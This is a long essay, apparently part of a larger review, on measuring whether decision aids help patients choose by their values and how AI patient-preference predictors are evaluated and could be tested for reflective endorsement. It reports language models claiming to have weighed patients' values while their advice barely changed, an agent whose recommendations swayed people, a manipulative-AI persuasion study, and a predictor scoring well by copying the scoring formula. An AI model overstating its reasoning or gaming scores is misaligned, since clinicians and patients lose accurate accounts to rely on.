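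The evidence is mixed on whether exercises that show people their best match do better on concordance than those that don't. If circularity alone determined the results, they should do much better. Witteman and colleagues thought in 2016 that showing people what their values implied was the most promising feature of these exercises, but only 3 of the 20 evaluations they reviewed had reported concordance. In the 2021 meta-analysis, exercises with this feature did not do significantly better on concordance, although they did somewhat better in the few studies that compared exercises directly. In *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (2026), van Til, Peay and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and couldn't conclude that giving people more information about their preferences improves concordance. Only 11 of the studies compared predicted preferences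 with intended or actual choices, and only two of those measured intentions both before and after the exercise.

### Telling a benefit from an artefact

One remedy is to measure values separately from the exercise. In the largest colon cancer experiment, participants said whether they preferred a colostomy to death before they used any tool, so their answers to the tool's own questions didn't determine their score. Dividing points also improved concordance, and the 2021 meta-analysis lists that strategy separately from the decision-analytic models. The improvement in that experiment was therefore probably more than an artefact. But participants had answered the question shortly before and may have wanted to be consistent. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge assuming that people's values were valid and stable during the experiments.

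Researchers could also ask about values again some weeks later, using a different method. If the choices of people who had used the model still fitted their later answers better than the control group's choices fitted theirs, that would be stronger evidence of a benefit. Ideally, researchers would ask before treatment can affect the answers. This won't always be possible for patients with cancer, but people waiting for a knee replacement often have months.

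A more direct test would be to give some participants a deliberately wrong match in an imaginary decision, then explain this to them afterwards. If they followed it as often as others followed an accurate match, high concordance scores would mostly reflect compliance. If they tended to reject it, they must have been comparing the suggestion with something other than the model's answer, such as their own sense of what mattered.

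Later regret is useful here because it doesn't depend on the model's formula, and in a large randomized trial luck should affect both groups about equally. Results so far are inconsistent. One trial in the 2021 review found that an exercise reduced regret, but not until a year after people carried out their decision. In another, with 374 women choosing treatment for abnormal uterine bleeding, conjoint analysis didn't reduce regret.

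### Preferences that form during the exercise

Measuring values separately works best if patients already have settled values. The theory of constructed preferences holds that people facing an unfamiliar decision often don't, and that they form a preference while answering the questions, partly from whatever the questions bring to mind. Bansback and colleagues contrast medical decisions with shopping. Shoppers learn what they like by trial and error, but few people choose a treatment for lung cancer more than once.

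The 2013 edition of *Clarifying Values* cites a study of men with early prostate cancer who used a decision aid. Within a few hours, almost all of them changed which attributes they said affected their decision, although they had already discussed treatment with a urologist and a radiation oncologist. This shows that their first answers weren't settled, but they may still have had values beforehand, since the aid may have taught them something that made a different attribute relevant.

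Randomized comparisons between exercises are better evidence, because the groups should have similar values beforehand. The 2016 review describes a trial in which 920 American and Australian adults considered bowel cancer screening. Seventy percent of those who did a rating and ranking exercise said that reducing risk was the most important attribute, compared with 49 percent of those who did a discrete-choice experiment and 55 percent of those who read a balance sheet of benefits and harms. The exercise seems to have affected what people said mattered most.

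Yet the groups didn't differ in which screening test they preferred or in how clear they felt about their values. Their concordance rates could therefore differ because of the exercise alone. Suppose one test reduced risk the most, and researchers expected everyone who put risk reduction first to choose it. They would expect 70 percent of one group and 49 percent of another to choose that test, even though the groups' test preferences were similar.

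Preferences may be easier to influence when the option is unfamiliar. In a similar trial with 911 men, the type of exercise affected whether they chose a prostate cancer test that was described but not named. The difference disappeared when the researchers called it the PSA test, a common blood test. Many of the men had probably heard of it and already had an opinion.

The order in which people read information can also affect how they view an option. Bansback and colleagues cite a study of women at high risk of breast cancer who were considering tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk. Women who read about its harms first viewed it more favourably than women who read about its benefits first.

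### Better and worse ways to form a preference

Even if preferences depend on the exercise, some choices may still be more faithful to a patient's values than others. The usual argument is that some ways of forming a preference are better than others. A preference based on accurate facts and a full list of attributes deserves more weight than one that depends on which side effect the leaflet listed first. Researchers can therefore check how a preference was formed, even if the patient had no settled preference before the exercise.

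Some requirements are fairly uncontroversial. van Til and colleagues say that attributes should be relevant and balanced, so that no option has an unfair advantage. They also shouldn't overlap. If a knee replacement exercise lists "walking further" and "being more active" separately, a patient who cares about mobility may count the same benefit twice and seem keener on surgery than she is. Letting patients add their own attributes would also help, but only 3 of the 50 studies in the review allowed this.

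Researchers agree less about how much patients should deliberate. Making patients face trade-offs seems sensible, since they can't have everything they rate highly. But the 2013 edition of *Clarifying Values* cites research from outside health care suggesting that listing reasons can draw attention to what is easiest to put into words. A man may write down the cost and length of treatment but leave out a dread of hospitals he can't easily explain. On this view, reacting to whole options, as in conjoint analysis, might capture more of what matters to him. Most of that research involved familiar or hypothetical choices, so it may not apply to a new and serious medical decision.

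Developers rarely explain which of these ways of thinking their exercise is meant to support. Crossnohere, Negash and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 tools in *Values Clarification Methods in Decision Support Tools for Lung Cancer Screening*. Thirteen of the tools had an interactive exercise, and only one of those used a method based on theory.

The most practical test is probably whether a preference stays the same across more than one sound exercise. If a patient's ranking, point allocation and conjoint answers all favour surgery, and still do a few weeks later, researchers have good grounds for saying that surgery fits her values. If the exercises give different results even though she understands the facts, the two options may suit her about equally well. Researchers should then record that her values don't determine the choice, rather than counting her choice as a match or a mismatch.

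## Scoring AI predictions of what patients would choose

Patients must be able to answer questions to rank goals or divide points between them, and many can't. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70 percent of deaths in American intensive care units result from decisions to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but only about 5 percent of patients can make these decisions themselves. If a patient has left no written instructions, a surrogate, usually a close relative, has to decide. In many countries, surrogates are supposed to use "substituted judgment", choosing what the patient would have chosen.

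*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (that this is the right decision to make). Researchers can test answers to the factual question, at least roughly, and they started with relatives' answers.

### How accurate surrogates are

Surrogates are often said to predict patients' treatment choices correctly 68 percent of the time. The figure comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review that pooled 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients read scenarios in which they were too ill to decide, and said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In one scenario, the patient had been in a coma for months after a stroke and was unlikely to wake up. The surrogates separately predicted the patients'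 answers.

The 68 percent therefore describes how well relatives guess answers to a questionnaire. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, explain that researchers use imaginary cases because they can't find out what a patient in a coma wants. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are frightened and grieving. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably, so a prediction that matched a patient's answer last year could be wrong today.

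A percentage like this also means little unless we know how many patients wanted the treatment. In a study also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered hypothetical strokes, and surrogates correctly predicted the other person's choice about a clot-dissolving drug 96 percent of the time. But nearly everyone wanted the drug, and kappa was only 0.18.

In the 2006 review, surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. The second finding is surprising, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review in which the median accuracy was 71 percent, includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had talked to the patient about preferences did considerably better. In another study, of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient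 discuss values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew* cites more recent work on couples in which planning ahead didn't predict how well people knew their partner's wishes.

### From one rule for everybody to a model of one person

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a computer could match surrogates' accuracy without knowing anything about the patient. Their simple rule, based on surveys of the American public, predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and surrogates judging the same scenarios were right in 78.4 percent. Both figures are higher than 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many involved the patient's current health or familiar conditions such as a coma.

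Relatives may still know something useful. They may have correctly predicted the choices of some unusual patients whom the rule got wrong, while making mistakes about some ordinary patients. If so, a surrogate who also knew what most people choose might predict better than relatives or the rule alone.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* dates the formal proposal for a patient preference predictor to 2014, when Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested surveying large numbers of people about hypothetical illnesses. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as a patient's age, religion and education to predict what the patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested a similar approach on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, one on information likely to be in medical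 records and one on richer data about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than a person's partner at predicting whether that person would want CPR, with accuracy of up to 70.6 percent on data held back from training. Whether that is a good result depends, again, on how many participants wanted CPR.

Critics of these predictors object to using demographic facts even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose 90 percent of educated older men from some group would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced dementia. A doctor who withholds antibiotics from one such man for that reason has relied on what other people want, and the patient may have had his own reasons for wanting treatment.

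*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way around this objection. Its predictor, the P4, would be a large language model fine-tuned (trained further) on material by or about one patient. This material could include emails, medical records, answers to questions about imaginary treatments, and discrete-choice experiments, perhaps in the form of a game.

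In one example, S, a 26-year-old woman, is in a vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to continue tube feeding. A population-level predictor might predict that most young women like her would refuse it. A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) might predict from her own writing and past decisions that she would probably want it. It would also estimate how sure she would be of that choice and how she would want other people to decide for her.

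In 2026 the P4 was still a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they haven't finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that 18 years after the original idea, no hospital or clinic had adopted any preference predictor. Researchers have tested only simpler systems.

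### Predicting choices from a few earlier answers

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model much weaker than current ones. They gave it choices made by 50 synthetic patients, generated with a statistical model of real answers from people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient chose 48 times between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and cost.

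GPT-4 predicted 20 of each patient's choices from the other 28. It got 70.5 percent right when every patient had the same 28 sample questions, and 69.9 percent when the researchers picked the questions at random. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 53 percent with 5 sample answers, barely better than chance, and 64 percent with 10, after which it levelled off. GPT-4 was more accurate when the two treatments were very different.

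Synthetic patients are convenient, but they have no reasons for their choices and never misread a question. The statistical model that generates their choices weights each attribute, much like the utility models researchers use to score concordance, and normally adds some random variation. No predictor can anticipate the random part, so 70 percent could be close to the best possible score or well short of it. In their follow-up, Cheng and colleagues describe earlier results of about 70 percent as predictions of average choices from homogeneous data, so those results don't show that a model can predict what an unusual patient wants.

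The follow-up, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), used 605 synthetic patients with differing preferences. Each patient made six choices, each between two donor kidneys that varied in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would wait for the transplant. GPT-4 predicted one of each patient's choices correctly 75.5 percent of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0 percent after seeing five.

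GPT-4 reached most of that accuracy after one answer. It may simply have predicted what nearly anyone would prefer, such as a kidney that works well for longer. Testing it with no earlier answers would show how much of its accuracy came from the individual's answers.

In another kidney experiment, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave several language models examples of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. The examples barely improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 or so answers was right 82 percent of the time, or 76 percent when people could also say they were undecided. The answers therefore contained enough information to predict from, which suggests that language models can fail to use personal information they are given. These were moral judgments about other people's treatment,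 which may be harder to predict than choices about one's own. Anyone who tests a language model this way should also fit a simple model to the same answers, because a simple model may do as well as a language model that is right 80 percent of the time.

### An agent trained by the person it speaks for

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), fifteen adults in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, trained an agent called ACPAgent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They first watched a two-minute video on planning future care and read an information sheet about CPR. Then they told the agent which activities and goals mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

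In each of five scenarios, each participant decided whether they would want CPR, read the agent's recommendation and its reasoning, and said whether they agreed. The agent used these responses in the next round.

Participants agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations, or 86.7 percent. But in nine of those cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite and changed their mind after the recommendation. The agent's recommendations matched participants' first choices in only 56 cases, or 75 percent.

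Sim and colleagues published every choice, so we can compare the agent with a simple rule that uses no information about individuals. They designed the first two scenarios to have a better prognosis than the other three. The rule in the table predicts that everyone wants CPR in those two and nobody wants it in the others.

| Scenario | Wanted CPR | Agent matched first choice | Simple rule matched |
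|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable illness | 12 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, 1 to 2 years to live | 8 of 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 of 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Long-term dependence, high cost | 6 of 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Weeks to live, family disagrees | 3 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 32 of 75 | 56 | 53 |

Overall the agent did only slightly better than the rule, and with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. It did better in the second and fourth scenarios, where people disagreed most and personal information should be most useful. It lost most of that advantage in the third, where it often recommended CPR to people who didn't want it. Of its 19 mismatches, 13 were errors of this kind. This seems more important than the overall percentage, because such a system might one day be used to represent unconscious patients.

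The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret. The agent's reasoning may have reminded people of something they cared about, making their second answer better than their first. Or they may have given way to a fluent argument about a subject they had only just read about. A later answer isn't necessarily more considered, and nobody tested what the participants knew about CPR. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, cites the 86.7 percent as agreement between participants and the system. Readers could easily take that to mean the agent predicted 86.7 percent of their choices.

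### Whether a model's advice follows stated values

A model can use a patient's values to predict a choice, but a model that advises doctors also has to change its advice when patients say what they want. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 do this. Basu used two case descriptions, one of a cancer patient and one of a patient with chest discomfort. In each of 104 trials, the description either included one of 12 statements of the patient's preferences, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or left preferences out. The model then recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

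Every model response included a claim that the patient's values had been taken into account. The ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. The largest possible shift is 4 points, so this is 13 to 27 percent of the maximum, which matches the paper's own index. In the text, Basu incorrectly gives the figure as 3 to 7 percent.

For eight of the statements, Basu had decided in advance which way the advice should move. DeepSeek-R1's advice moved in the expected direction every time, Claude's and GPT-5.2's did so 75 percent of the time, and Gemini's 62.5 percent. Without any stated preferences, GPT-5.2's advice averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude's and Gemini's averaged 2.0. Advice that starts at 2 can move only one point towards gentler treatment, so the scale may explain part of the difference in sensitivity between the models.

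Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive to the patient's values. Asking it to list those values first made its advice slightly less sensitive to them. Making it score each treatment against several criteria helped a little, but none of the improvements was statistically significant.

It isn't clear how much the advice should have changed. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same first test whether she prefers a long life or a comfortable one, and a model that recommended it both times would be right but would score badly. The models themselves also produced the ratings of aggressiveness. Still, the study gives good reason not to trust a model's statement that it has considered a patient's values. Patients' statements that they feel informed pose a similar problem.

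### What counted as the right answer

None of these studies scored predictions against real treatment decisions. The studies of surrogates, the Swiss models and ACPAgent scored them against people's answers about imaginary or future situations. Cheng and colleagues scored them against choices generated by a statistical model, and Basu used an expected direction.

None of them used a knowledge test to decide which answers should count, or checked that a choice fitted the person's values. A predictor can therefore score well by reproducing misunderstandings. Someone who believes that CPR nearly always works may ask for it in every scenario, and a system that predicts this will be marked correct. A predictor trained and scored on the choices of people who had read the government's booklet in the Australian bowel screening trial could have done very well and still been wrong about what many of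 them would have chosen after reading the decision aid.

Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully validate predictions for patients who have lost capacity. These patients may never have thought about the question, and they may die without being able to confirm the prediction. If they recover, the illness may have changed what they want. Earp and colleagues recommend testing how well predictors and surrogates predict the choices of competent people, and where possible studying people shortly before they lose capacity. This is a reasonable way to find out which method is better, though it doesn't deal with the problem of misinformed answers.

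*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* is optimistic about accuracy partly because of a study of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer questioned each person for two hours, and the researchers then gave the transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person. The paper gives the model's accuracy as about 85 percent and says that similar accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85 percent is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, for example, the model would have been right about 68 percent of the time, which is the usual figure for surrogates. The 85 percent therefore isn't comparable with the surrogates' 68 percent. This doesn't show that the model is no better than a surrogate, because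 the questions were different.

A planned test at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, would come closer to real decisions. *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, a news report, describes a researcher's plan to predict patients' preferences from their injuries, medical history, earlier choices and demographic data. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right, which excludes everyone who died, including those who had refused treatment. Survivors will also know the outcome, and someone who is glad to be alive may say she would have wanted the treatment even if she would have refused it beforehand.

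### Accuracy and respect for autonomy

The main argument for predictors is that the alternatives are poor. Relatives are often wrong about what the patient would choose and often distressed by having to decide, and some patients have no one to speak for them. Decades of campaigns encouraging people to write advance directives have had limited success. Earp and colleagues argue that a P4 no more accurate than a relative could still be worth having, because it would be quick, could draw on more recent information, and might relieve families of some of the burden.

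The philosopher Marco Annoni objects that even a perfectly accurate prediction wouldn't be enough, because respecting someone's autonomy requires that they take part in the decision, as well as that it reach the outcome they would have picked. A bank that correctly predicted a customer would agree to give £100 to a charity still couldn't take the money without asking. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 would draw on the patient's own words and behaviour, so it would stay connected to their values in a way that population averages don't. Annoni finds this unconvincing, because a remark in an email expresses an attitude and isn't an act of deciding.

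Annoni seems right that a prediction isn't consent, but neither is a husband's guess about what his wife would choose. She may, however, have chosen him to speak for her. People could also choose a predictor in advance, and in 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that advance directives could ask people whether they would prefer a surrogate or a statistical prediction. The predictor's accuracy matters a good deal once someone has chosen it.

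Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, also objects that a P4 is unnecessary if a patient's messages and records show what she would want, because doctors and relatives should read them directly. If they don't show this, the P4 will fall back on patterns from its general training and give an answer that only sounds personal. Nobody could tell from the answer whether it was based on her messages and records or on those general patterns.

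Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. For most of her life she belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support is a sin, and she often said she agreed. More recently she told a close friend she had doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce what she had said most often. A person reading her messages could see which were recent and whom she was talking to.

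Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead of a P4. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date, source and a link. It would list statements for and against the treatment and leave the decision to the family and doctors. It would expose more private material than a P4, including other people's messages, so Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could check the results first.

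This would be easier to verify than a P4's answer, and in Alice's case it would clearly be better. But the dilemma leaves out evidence that is useful only in combination. A person's answers in a discrete-choice experiment can together predict fairly well what she would choose in a new situation, even though no single answer can. Sorting quotations also takes judgment. Marchegiani's sample output lists signing up as an organ donor among the signs that Alice might not want life support, although plenty of donors would want every chance to live. Relatives would still have to interpret what they read, so someone should test whether the retriever helps them predict the patient's choice more accurately.

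If a predictor became very accurate, families might find it hard to disagree with it. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that surrogates and doctors might be morally or even legally obliged to follow it, which would stop them from doing what they believed was best for the patient. Researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*. Of these, 21 supported the idea of using predictors but wanted surrogates to decide how to use them, and some worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

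## Using the same measures to test predictions of reflective endorsement

Decision aid trials inform patients before recording what they choose, but tests of AI predictors have mostly skipped this step. A better test would record the prediction, help the person learn the facts and think, and then see what they choose. Many people say they want AI that could pass such a test. In a survey in *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should reason more as people do, over 25 percent of participants called it essential that an AI decide as they would "with sufficient time and information", and another 25 percent called it very desirable.

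### A trial of predictions

The proposed design in the table follows patients whose surgeons have offered them a knee replacement, though other preference-sensitive decisions would also work. Most of its steps come from existing decision aid trials.

| Step | What happens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients say which option they prefer, how sure they are and what matters to them | Healthwise's leaflet and several trials |
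| 2 | The AI predicts each patient's later choice, and researchers lock the predictions away | New |
| 3 | Researchers randomly assign patients to the decision aid or usual information | Standard in decision aid trials |
| 4 | Patients take a knowledge test | The MMIC and Sepucha's instruments |
| 5 | Researchers record the option each patient chooses and the treatment they receive | Sepucha's work on decision quality |
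| 6 | Researchers ask again months later whether patients stand by the choice | Regret studies, though none used the answers to score a prediction |

The AI should predict what each patient will choose with the aid and what she will choose without it. Researchers should store both predictions before randomization and keep them from patients and clinicians. Some participants in the ACPAgent study changed their minds to match the agent's recommendations after reading them, and the same effect would ruin this test. Simple predictors should get the same information as the AI, so that researchers can see whether the AI does any better.

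The usual-information group is needed because people change their answers even when they learn nothing new. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and included the same six pairs in every session. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. If someone gives their usual answer 80 percent of the time, their answers on two occasions will differ about a third of the time. A smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also found unstable answers about who should get a kidney. Some deliberation events in *Beyond Polarization* (2026) had a control group that answered the same surveys before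 and after.

The timing of the last question also matters. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) cites research suggesting that quick judgments depend on whatever is most noticeable, while later ones can take account of consequences and longer-term goals. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement formally, relative to a chosen date. A person endorses what happened if, by their preferences on that date, they wouldn't prefer any readily available alternative. Someone could therefore endorse a choice in March but no longer endorse it in September, so researchers should fix the date in advance.

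For a knee replacement, a good time to ask patients about their decision would be shortly before the operation. They often wait months for surgery, so they have time to reconsider before the result can affect their answers. Researchers could ask again afterwards, but an infection or a very good recovery would influence their answers.

### Why the people who switch matter most

Suppose 200 patients use the aid, and 160 keep their first choice while 40 switch to the other option. Predicting "no change" for everyone is right 80 percent of the time. An AI model correctly predicts 150 of the 160 patients who keep their choice and 16 of the 40 who switch, so it is right for 166 of the 200, or 83 percent.

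The three extra points could easily be luck, since the model did better than "no change" on 16 patients and worse on 10. But of the 26 patients the model predicted would switch, 16 (62 percent) did, compared with only 24 (14 percent) of the 174 it predicted would keep their choice. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model can therefore partly predict who will change their mind, though its overall accuracy barely shows this.

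Two models can also have the same overall accuracy and be quite different:

| Predictor | Right about the 160 who kept their choice | Right about the 40 who switched | Overall accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No change" | 160 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 80% | 50% |
| Coin toss | 80 (50%) | 20 (50%) | 50% | 50% |
| The model above | 150 (94%) | 16 (40%) | 83% | 67% |
| A bolder model | 134 (84%) | 32 (80%) | 83% | 82% |

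The 160 patients made the same choice before and after reflection, so anyone who had asked them at the start could have predicted their later choice. The other 40 changed their choice after reflection. Their cases show whether the AI adds anything to asking people what they want, which is why the first choice is the baseline for judging its predictions.

Errors about the 160 patients who later confirmed their choice still matter, because acting on a false prediction of a switch would override that choice. The model that predicts more switches makes 26 of these errors, and the other makes 10. Such errors may be acceptable if the prediction only prompts a doctor to talk to the patient again, but much less so if it decides treatment for someone who is unconscious.

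Some of the 40 would probably have switched without the aid. Suppose 20 of 200 patients with usual information also switch. Because the model made its predictions before randomization, researchers can find the patients in both groups whom it expected to switch if they got the aid:

| Prediction if given the aid | Switched with the aid | Switched with usual information |
|---|---|---|
| Will switch | 16 of 26 (62%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
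| Will keep first choice | 24 of 174 (14%) | 14 of 174 (8%) |

The aid raised switching by 38 percentage points among the patients the model picked and by 6 points among the rest. Each row is still a randomized comparison. If 16 of the 26 patients given usual information had switched too, the model would have been good at finding people who waver, but not people whose choice depends on the information.

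No model is likely to predict all the switchers, because some answers may change unpredictably, such as when someone was tired. Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of AI model on people's kidney choices, and error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent.

### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to follow all six steps. The closest use deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced information and time for discussion, and then survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. This is close to reflective endorsement, but it applies to a group rather than an individual.

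Researchers were estimating informed opinion long before language models. In one method, they compare the opinions of better- and worse-informed people with similar backgrounds to estimate what everyone would say if well informed. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared such estimates with deliberative polling results for the same respondents and found the two broadly similar. On most issues, information changed the group's overall opinion only modestly, because individual changes tended to cancel out. An estimate can therefore be accurate for the group without identifying which individuals would change their minds.

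Language models have done worse. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) created 498 simulated citizens, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real survey respondent. They ran the simulation with six language models. The simulated citizens answered the question, read short summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

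| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| Six models, lowest to highest | 28.7 to 89.0 | 34.0 to 63.3 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel favoured resuming it. Jang and colleagues didn't compare the models with a prediction of no change, but their figures allow that comparison. A prediction that the panel would stay at 57.0 percent would have been off by 2.2 points, while the closest model was off by 10.1. Telling the simulated citizens their respondent's real first answer brought the results closer, mainly because they tended to repeat it. Even then, the closest model was off by 5.4 points.

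The comparison doesn't show how many real panel members switched, because people who changed sides in opposite directions would cancel out and the figures leave out anyone undecided. The organisers released individual answers only from the first survey, so nobody can use this poll to test predictions about individuals. The models also knew how the real poll had ended. This doesn't seem to have affected the results much, since using a fictional plant name brought no model more than 2 points closer. A trial that records its predictions beforehand would avoid the problem.

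Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used America in One Room, a 2019 event for 526 registered voters. They gave five older models 13 facts about each voter and had the models answer the survey before and after reading balanced briefings. Some questions measured hostility toward people in the other party by asking about their competence and reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 10, hostility fell by 0.21 points among the real participants and by 1.04 to 1.42 points in the answers from three of the models. It rose by 0.50 points in GPT-5.1's answers and hardly changed in DeepSeek V3's.

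Wali and Tayyab count DeepSeek's result as a failure, which is reasonable for a system meant to simulate deliberation. But DeepSeek came closest to the real participants on this average, because their views had changed so little. Comparing averages can therefore favour a model that never predicts change. In another experiment, they replaced the briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, and the average hostility given by both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still fell by 0.75 points. Studies that measure before-and-after shifts in a model's answers therefore need a control group, just as studies of people do.

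The treatments also differed, which may explain some of the mismatch. The real voters took part in moderated discussions and heard from competing experts, while the main simulation used only the briefings.

Studies that match each model to one person get closer to the proposed test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) studied "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. In one experiment, 1,001 people rated their support for a universal basic income from 0 to 100, wrote an argument for the other side, then rated their support again. On average they moved 6.17 points towards the other side, while their twins moved 2.80 points.

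The spread of these shifts is more informative than the averages. The standard deviation was 14.80 for people and 2.43 for twins. Some people changed their answers a great deal, while nearly all the twins made similar small adjustments. People and twins received slightly different instructions, which might explain part of this. Peng and colleagues compared the size of the shifts but not whether each twin's answers shifted when its own person's did. They have published the data, so somebody could check.

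Their results across the whole project also show why simple baselines matter. The twins' accuracy was 74.8 percent on a measure that gives partial credit for close answers, compared with 74.6 percent for models given only 14 demographic facts and 62.9 percent for random answers. The twins did better at capturing differences between people, but the average correlation between a twin's answers and its own person's answers was only 0.20.

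*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models simulate 341 people who rated a political statement, saw other people's ratings and could then revise their own. The models' changes correlated only weakly with the real ones, and people changed their ratings less than the models did. The study tests conformity more than reflection, because participants saw what others believed but not balanced evidence. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also finds significant differences in how models and people respond to the same arguments.

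The most encouraging result comes from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), in which four models predicted how far people's beliefs would shift after talking to a manipulative AI. Their predictions correlated with the actual shifts at 0.38 to 0.46, so some individual change is predictable. But these models used the content of the conversation, which can show that someone is being persuaded, whereas a predictor in the proposed trial would have to make its predictions beforehand. The study also measured change caused by manipulation, which is different from change through reflection.

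### Two ways to get a misleading score

The decision aid affects which patients pass the knowledge test and choose in line with their values, as it did in the screening trials. This complicates scoring the AI only on those patients, which seems natural because reflective endorsement requires an informed person.

Suppose each group contains 100 patients, of whom 40 are keen readers. In both groups, the AI correctly predicts the choices of 90 percent of the keen readers and 60 percent of the others, so its accuracy among all patients is 72 percent. With usual information, only 20 patients pass the knowledge test, all of them keen readers, and the AI correctly predicts 18 of their choices (90 percent). With the aid, all 40 keen readers and 20 others pass, and the AI correctly predicts 48 of their 60 choices (80 percent). Among patients who passed, the AI seems worse at predicting the choices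 of those who used the aid, although it predicts equally well in both full groups. Randomization made the full groups alike, but it didn't make the patients who passed alike.

Researchers should therefore score each patient as a member of the group they were assigned to. Some will still be uninformed, so their choices are a poor guide to what they would endorse. Improving the aid would help more than dropping these patients from the analysis. Researchers could explain the facts again to anyone who failed the test, until nearly everyone passed. They could also report results for informed patients separately, as long as they only compared predictors on the same patients and didn't use these results to compare the two trial groups.

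The other problem is that an AI given the ratings researchers use to calculate concordance can score well by applying the same formula and always predicting the "concordant" option. A patient can similarly score well by accepting a decision aid's suggestion.

Imagine that a formula based on patients' ratings picks the option that 140 of the 200 patients go on to choose. A model that copies the formula would have these scores:

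| How researchers score the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the prediction fit the patient's ratings? | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Does it match the patient's choice? | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Does it match the choice, counting only concordant patients? | 140 of 140 (100%) |

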